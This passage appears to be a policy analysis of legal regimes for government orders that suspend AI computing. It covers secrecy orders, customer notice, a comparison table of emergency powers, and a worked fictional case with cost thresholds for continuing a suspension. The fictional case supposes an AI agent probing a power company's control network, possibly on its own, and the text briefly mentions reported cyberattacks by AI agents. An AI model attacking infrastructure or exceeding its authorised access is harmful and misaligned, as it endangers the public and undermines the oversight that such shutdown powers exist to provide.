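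Even so, the House had already passed versions of the bill twice without either becoming law. The Senate received the latest version on 14 September and sent it to the Judiciary Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025*. The Senate appears to have taken no further action by early December. In January, Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *NDO Fairness Act of 2026* (2026). Like the AI Kill Switch Act, these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January.

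### Telling one person at the customer's company

Under the House bill, a judge could not order complete secrecy if it would be safe to use a milder measure, such as notifying someone within the customer's organisation or its lawyers. If investigators suspect one employee of a large company, for instance, the cloud provider could tell the company's chief lawyer without alerting the employee.

This would bring cloud searches closer to the older practice of taking a warrant to an office. The customer would then at least know about the search and could object, for example, that some of the files were confidential legal advice. The bill would require prosecutors to state whether they suspected the customer and whether it already knew about the investigation, which would help a judge decide whether telling the customer was safe.

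The person told about the order would also have to keep it secret. A general counsel could start preserving records or checking for other damage, but might have trouble explaining the work to colleagues. The bill also does not clearly let the customer's lawyer challenge the order, except perhaps on the provider's behalf. Congress could fix this by giving the right to contest an order to anyone the court allows to know about it.

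The approach would not work at every company. A two-person start-up may have no lawyer, and at a small company the only senior person may be the suspect. At a larger company, the general counsel may report to an executive under investigation. A judge could then choose an outside lawyer or a board member.

For compute suspensions, it would work best when investigators suspect the customer's AI agent rather than its staff. In the Brown University example, the agent might read the company's email, so an official could telephone the general counsel or visit in person once the machines were off. The lawyer could get the full reasons within hours, while other staff received a short notice that the government had ordered the stop. The company could then look for copies of the agent elsewhere on its systems, which would also help the government.

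### What cloud contracts can promise

Cloud companies commonly promise in their contracts to tell business customers when a government demands their data, unless the law forbids it. A secrecy order overrides that promise while it is in force. The Utah court recognised, in a passage Robart quoted, that such an order could stop "an innocent provider from fulfilling contractual notice and privacy obligations". Microsoft argued that secrecy also cost it money by weakening customers' confidence in its cloud services.

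A provider's promise to notify customers of data demands may not help a customer whose machines the government has stopped, because the agency may not have asked for any data. Contracts usually deal with suspension in separate clauses, which mainly protect the provider when a customer fails to pay, breaks the rules or creates a security risk. A customer that depends on rented computing should look for a clause on government suspension orders. It could require notice within a few hours, a copy of the order where the law allows, and access to stored data that the order does not cover.

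Such a clause could require the provider to ask the court for permission to tell the customer's general counsel, and to contest any secrecy order with no end date, but the provider would still have to obey a gag order. Large customers can probably negotiate such terms. A small business that accepts a standard contract online usually cannot, so it would need Congress to require notice.

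## Comparison of the cases and a worked compute order

The table compares the main emergency powers. It omits the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which did not stop any computing. In the last two rows, the time limits apply to secrecy, not to suspension.

| Power | Who orders | First time limit | Renewal | First outside review | Deadline for that review | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
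| Commerce letter, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | None | Not needed | Court, on narrow grounds | None | None required |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | None | Not needed | D.C. Circuit | None | Required, without reasons |
| California plan | State officials | None | Not needed | Court | None | Not specified |
| EU interim measures on AI models | European Commission | None | Not needed | General Court | None | None required |
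| EU Digital Services Act, Article 51(3) | Court, at a regulator's request | Four weeks | Up to a maximum the court sets | Court | Before the order starts | Chance to comment beforehand |
| Restraining order, Rule 65 | Federal judge | 14 days | Once | Same judge | Before the order starts | None required for non-parties |
| SEC trading suspension | SEC | 10 business days | Not on the same facts | Federal appeals court | None | Public list |
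| FAA emergency order | FAA | None | Not needed | NTSB law judge | Five days | Copy to "persons affected" |
| Railway emergency order | Transportation Secretary | 30 days, if a review is unfinished | By written finding | Federal appeals court | None | Not mentioned |
| Power plant order, section 202(c) | Energy Secretary | 90 days in some cases | Unlimited | Federal appeals court | None | Published order |
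| DEA suspension | DEA | None | Not needed | Federal court | None | None required |
| Indian internet shutdown | Home secretary | 15 days | Unlimited | High Court | None | Published order |
| National security letter gag | FBI | None | Not needed | Federal court | "Expeditiously" | Forbidden |
| Secrecy order, section 2705(b) | Judge | None | Not needed | Same judge | Before the order starts | Forbidden |

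All of these powers except the EU's four-week restriction can take effect before affected customers have a say. Someone can usually go to court afterwards, but only the NTSB's law judge must finish the review within a set number of days.

The biggest difference is whether an order ends or continues if nobody acts. A restraining order, an SEC suspension or an Indian shutdown ends unless officials extend or replace it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, California's plan and the EU's interim measures, an order continues until an official lifts it or somebody persuades a court to lift it.

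On notice, the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* refers investors to a list of companies whose shares it has suspended from trading. The aviation code, as GovInfo reproduces it, goes further and requires the FAA to include findings of fact in an order and to serve it on the parties and "the persons affected by the order". Similar wording in a compute law would give a customer a good argument that the agency owed it a copy. But the same code lets the FAA issue emergency orders "with or without notice", so the drafters would need to make clear that the agency must still send a copy afterward.

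### An invented case

The following case is fictional, and most of its figures are assumptions. A developer rents 16,000 processors from a compute provider and uses them to run an AI agent for 2,000 business customers, including several hospitals. One Monday morning the provider's engineers notice the agent's machines probing the control network of a power company. At noon an agency orders the provider to stop all 16,000 processors.

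Nobody yet knows the cause. An attacker may have taken over the agent, or the agent may have started doing this on its own. The power company may also have hired one of the developer's customers to test its defences, in which case the traffic is harmless.

At $3 an hour each, the 16,000 processors cost $1.152 million a day (16,000 × 24 × $3). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price in November 2026 of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips and $1.60 for the previous group. The daily cost could therefore range from about $0.6 million to $2.1 million, though a developer renting this many processors would probably get a discount.

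The rent does not include the customers' losses. If each of the 2,000 businesses loses an average of $1,924 a day, those losses add $3.848 million and bring the total to $5 million a day. The table gives the cost for three days (the hearing deadline in *Lee v. Thornton*), 14 days (the length of a restraining order) and 60 days (the time the AI Kill Switch Act allows for going to court).

| Length of suspension | Idle processors | Customers' losses | Total |
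|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $3.5 million | $11.5 million | $15 million |
| 14 days | $16.1 million | $53.9 million | $70 million |
| 60 days | $69.1 million | $230.9 million | $300 million |

The cost of idle processors would be much lower if the provider could rent them to someone else in the meantime, but it could not do that if the agency needed the machines left untouched as evidence.

### When to continue the suspension

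Each day the agency can keep the machines off or let them restart. Call the cost of keeping them off for another day c. The expected harm from letting them run depends on the chance that the workload is dangerous (p), the chance that a dangerous workload does its damage on any given day (λ, the Greek letter lambda) and the size of that damage (H). Multiplying the three gives the expected harm for one day, so the agency should continue the suspension while

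p × λ × H > c

Dividing both sides by λ × H gives the lowest probability of danger that justifies another day, c ÷ (λ × H). Suppose λ is 0.01, a one in a hundred chance each day, and a successful attack on the power company would do $1 billion of damage. A workload known to be dangerous would then do an expected $10 million of harm a day. If the agency counts only the processors, the threshold is 1.152 ÷ 10, or about 0.115. If it also counts the customers' losses, the threshold is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5.

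Counting customers' losses therefore more than quadruples the threshold, but the provider that receives the order may know little about those losses. A hospital could report what it would lose in a day without the agent, if the procedure allowed it to submit that information.

The simpler rule fits better here because the hospitals lose a useful service whether or not the agent is dangerous. Counting c only if the workload turns out to be harmless would suit a tenant who had rented the machines purely to attack someone, since stopping that attack would lose nothing worth protecting. The threshold would then be c ÷ (λ × H + c), which is 0.10 for the processors alone and 0.33 with the customers' losses.

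The rule also assumes that the only choices are a full suspension and an unrestricted restart. Suppose p is 0.6 and blocking the agent's outgoing internet connections would cut λ to 0.001 while costing customers $1 million a day. The block's expected daily cost would be $1.6 million, including $0.6 million of remaining risk. A full suspension would cost $5 million a day and an unrestricted restart $6 million, so the block is by far the best choice if the engineers are right about how well it works.

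The AI Kill Switch Act only partly encourages milder measures. Under the U.S. House text, when officials write their rules, they must consider slowing a model down, reducing its share of computing power or disabling a single capability. The actions listed for emergency orders are blunter: stopping the model, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the technology down. That list isn't exhaustive, and an order must be proportionate, so the Secretary could probably order something milder.

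Officials can also reopen a service to some users first. In June, Commerce assessed the "diversion risks" of Mythos 5 before it let named organisations use the model again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The agency in the invented case could likewise restore hospitals' access first if the developer could separate their use of the agent from the suspicious activity.

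### Setting the review date by the evidence

If a dangerous agent restarts unchanged after 14 days, the suspension has only postponed the danger, at a cost of $70 million. Stopping the machines is worth the money mainly if someone uses the time to find out what happened or repair the fault. An order should therefore name the work that could change officials' minds, and the review should take place as soon as the results are due.

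Suppose p is 0.6 on Monday and an independent laboratory can examine the logs and a copy of the agent by Thursday. Its test detects 90 per cent of dangerous agents but wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. In 100 such cases, 60 agents would be dangerous and 40 harmless. The test would clear six of the dangerous agents and 36 of the harmless ones, so 14 per cent of the 42 cleared agents would be dangerous. It would flag the other 58, of which 54, or 93 per cent, would be dangerous.

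After a clean result, p falls to 0.14. The threshold is 0.5 when the agency counts customers' losses, so it should let the agent restart. If the agency counted only the processors, the threshold would be 0.115 and it would keep the machines off.

Moving the hearing from day three to day 14 would then cause a net loss of roughly $39 million, because each of the 11 extra days would cost $5 million and prevent only about $1.4 million of expected harm. If the laboratory needed ten days for its test, a hearing on day three could still check the original evidence and narrow the order, but the main review should wait for the test.

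Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have to preserve its records, and officials would have to verify by audit, inspection or "other forensic review" that it had carried out the order. The bill does not require them to use the same evidence to check whether the danger was real. The reviewers would already have access to the records, so this check would take little extra work.

Good records also make a quick test possible. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy had "real costs" with customers. Similar records might show whether the agent had probed other networks before Monday. But the developer would have to limit access to them because they might also contain hospital patients' information.

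Commerce did not specify in its June letter any finding or repair that would end the restrictions. When Lutnick lifted them, he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Another developer could not tell from his post what it would need to prove or how long that might take.

### Where the rule fails

λ is the least reliable number in the calculation, because nobody has a long record of dangerous AI agents from which to estimate how likely one is to do serious damage on a given day. If λ were 0.1, the agency could justify the $5 million daily cost with only a 5 per cent chance that the agent was dangerous. If λ were 0.001, the expected harm would be $1 million a day even if the agency were certain that the agent was dangerous, which would not justify the suspension. An official who had already decided what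 to do could therefore choose a λ to support almost any decision.

A reviewer can deal with this by calculating how high λ must be for the suspension to be worth $5 million a day. With p at 0.6 and H at $1 billion, λ must be above 0.0083, or about one in 120. An engineer who can't give a precise figure for λ may still have a defensible view on whether it exceeds that threshold. If experts' estimates fall on both sides of it, the agency should say so in the order and ask for a shorter extension.

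If an official says that the agent could do $100 billion of damage, the threshold drops to 0.5 per cent, and the agency could keep almost any suspicious workload off indefinitely. The rule also treats a certain loss of $10 million as equal to a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion. Many people would reasonably pay more than $10 million to avoid that chance if the disaster would kill people or do damage that nobody could repair.

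But a suspension can also do irreversible damage, for example if a hospital misses a diagnosis or the developer goes bankrupt. One sensible compromise is to accept weak evidence of a catastrophe for the first three days, when waiting costs $15 million, and to demand much stronger evidence after that. The agency would then have to support its estimate of H as well as its estimate of p.

The cost c can also change from day to day. It falls as customers find substitutes, but it can jump if a small developer loses its largest contract in the second week. A reviewer should therefore ask for current figures instead of multiplying the first day's loss by the number of days.

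### Automatic expiry and orders that last until a court acts

Suppose the court is busy and nobody rules for 60 days. Under automatic expiry, the agent restarts after 14 days and runs for the other 46. If it is dangerous, a 1 per cent daily risk gives about a 37 per cent chance of damage over those 46 days. Under a rule like California's, the machines stay off for all 60 days. The table adds the cost of stopping to the expected harm, counting at most one successful attack.

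| Evidence | Order expires after 14 days | Order lasts until the court acts |
|---|---|---|
| No test (p = 0.6) | $292 million | $300 million |
| Clean test (p = 0.14) | $123 million | $300 million |
| Incriminating test (p = 0.93) | $415 million | $300 million |

Without a test, the two rules cost almost the same, but that is a coincidence of the assumed numbers. Keeping the machines off after a clean test wastes a great deal of money, while automatic expiry after an incriminating test restarts an agent that is very probably dangerous. If the agency instead let the agent restart on day three after a clean result and otherwise kept it off for the full 60 days, the expected total cost would be about $206 million, well below that of either rule without a test.

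The two rules put the risk of delay on different people. Under automatic expiry, the power company and the households it supplies bear the risk that a dangerous agent restarts because a judge did not rule in time. They might be able to sue afterwards. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, Lost Coast Outpost reported. But a lawsuit would help them little if the developer cannot pay $1 billion.

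If the order lasts until a court acts, the developer and its customers together lose $5 million a day, while the agency pays nothing for the delay. The agency therefore has little reason to hurry, yet it holds some of the evidence and can affect how fast the case moves. Rule 65 does not correct this even when a judge issues the order, because the United States need not post security for losses from a wrongful order.

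For that reason, automatic expiry is the better starting point. Government lawyers will usually file their evidence by day ten if the order would otherwise end on day 14. If they file on time and the court is late, a single three-day extension would add $15 million to the cost of stopping, while waiting until day 60 would add $230 million. Congress could also make the government compensate the developer and its customers for later days if a court found that the agency should have lifted the order sooner. But officials might then give up justified suspensions too easily, so the law would have to limit payment to clear mistakes.

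The machines may stay off after a suspension order expires. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* describes foreign companies whose SEC suspensions led to much longer trading halts. Some of the companies were trying to end these halts by answering questions from the Nasdaq exchange. If a compute provider likewise kept the processors off, the losses would continue and the developer would have no government decision to challenge.

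### Four ways to tell customers

When the machines stop at noon on Monday, the provider has to decide what to tell its customer, the developer. The developer then has to notify the 2,000 businesses that use the agent.

| Notice | What it contains | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasons | The order, the evidence and how to contest it | The recipient can answer the case | It may reveal how investigators work |
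| Bare fact of an order | That an agency ordered the stop, and the review date | It discourages a restart elsewhere | The recipient cannot answer the case |
| Neutral outage message | That the service is down | It reveals least | The recipient may restart the job elsewhere |
| Delayed notice | Nothing about the order until a set date | Investigators get a fixed period of secrecy | The recipient may restart the job before that date |

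The neutral outage message would be a serious mistake in this case. A developer that thinks some hardware has failed will probably start its backup copy with another provider, perhaps within the hour. If the agent is dangerous, it will then be running again somewhere the agency is not watching, and the suspension will not have protected anyone.

Secrecy also weakens the order legally. Under Rule 65, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a restraining order binds even the parties only if they receive "actual notice" of it. A developer that restarted the agent elsewhere without knowing of the order would have a strong defence against contempt.

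The outage message might avoid warning a guilty developer, who could destroy evidence or move other copies of the agent, but the stopped machines are already a warning and a fuller notice may add little to it. Suppose that mentioning the order raises a guilty developer's chance of doing either by ten percentage points, while hiding it raises an innocent developer's chance of restarting the agent by 45 points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, secrecy makes sense only when officials are at least 82 per cent sure that the developer is guilty. If mentioning the order raised the guilty developer's chance by 40 points instead, officials would need to be only 53 per cent sure.

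Those percentages are guesses, but an agency asking for secrecy should have to address both risks. Investigators tend to focus on the suspect and may never have considered what an honest operations team does when a service fails.

Telling the developer only that an order exists is enough to prevent most accidental restarts, especially if the notice includes an instruction not to run the same agent elsewhere. The notice should also carry a reference number that the recipient can check with the agency, to guard against forgeries. In June a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but a small cloud tenant could not expect reporters to check its order.

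Anthropic's statement told customers that its other models were still available, which let them look for a substitute immediately. If a similar notice let customers in the invented case avoid half their losses, the daily cost of the suspension would fall from $5 million to about $3.1 million, and the threshold would drop from 0.5 to 0.31. Prompt notice would make it easier for the agency to justify keeping a doubtful workload off.

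The developer needs full reasons within a day or so, because without them it cannot look for a customer that was testing the power company's defences and send the agency the contract. The agency can show sensitive evidence to a judge in private, as the statute on FindLaw allows for national security letters, and give the developer a summary. The Congressional Research Service (2014) records that in the *Doe* litigation, a judge kept the gag in place after a private hearing but granted the recipient's request for an unclassified, redacted summary of the government's evidence. The 2,000 businesses need less detail, but the hospitals should learn whether they can trust the agent's recent work.

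Delayed notice is reasonable if officials are still looking for copies of the agent in other data centres and the agent can read the developer's email. The delay should have a fixed end, and someone has to prevent the developer's staff from restarting the agent in the meantime. The agency could telephone the developer's chief lawyer on Monday afternoon and have the provider tell the developer only that the order exists that evening, once investigators had checked the other sites. The lawyer could receive the main reasons by noon on Tuesday, and the agency would have to disclose the remaining details at Thursday's review or persuade a judge to keep them secret for longer.
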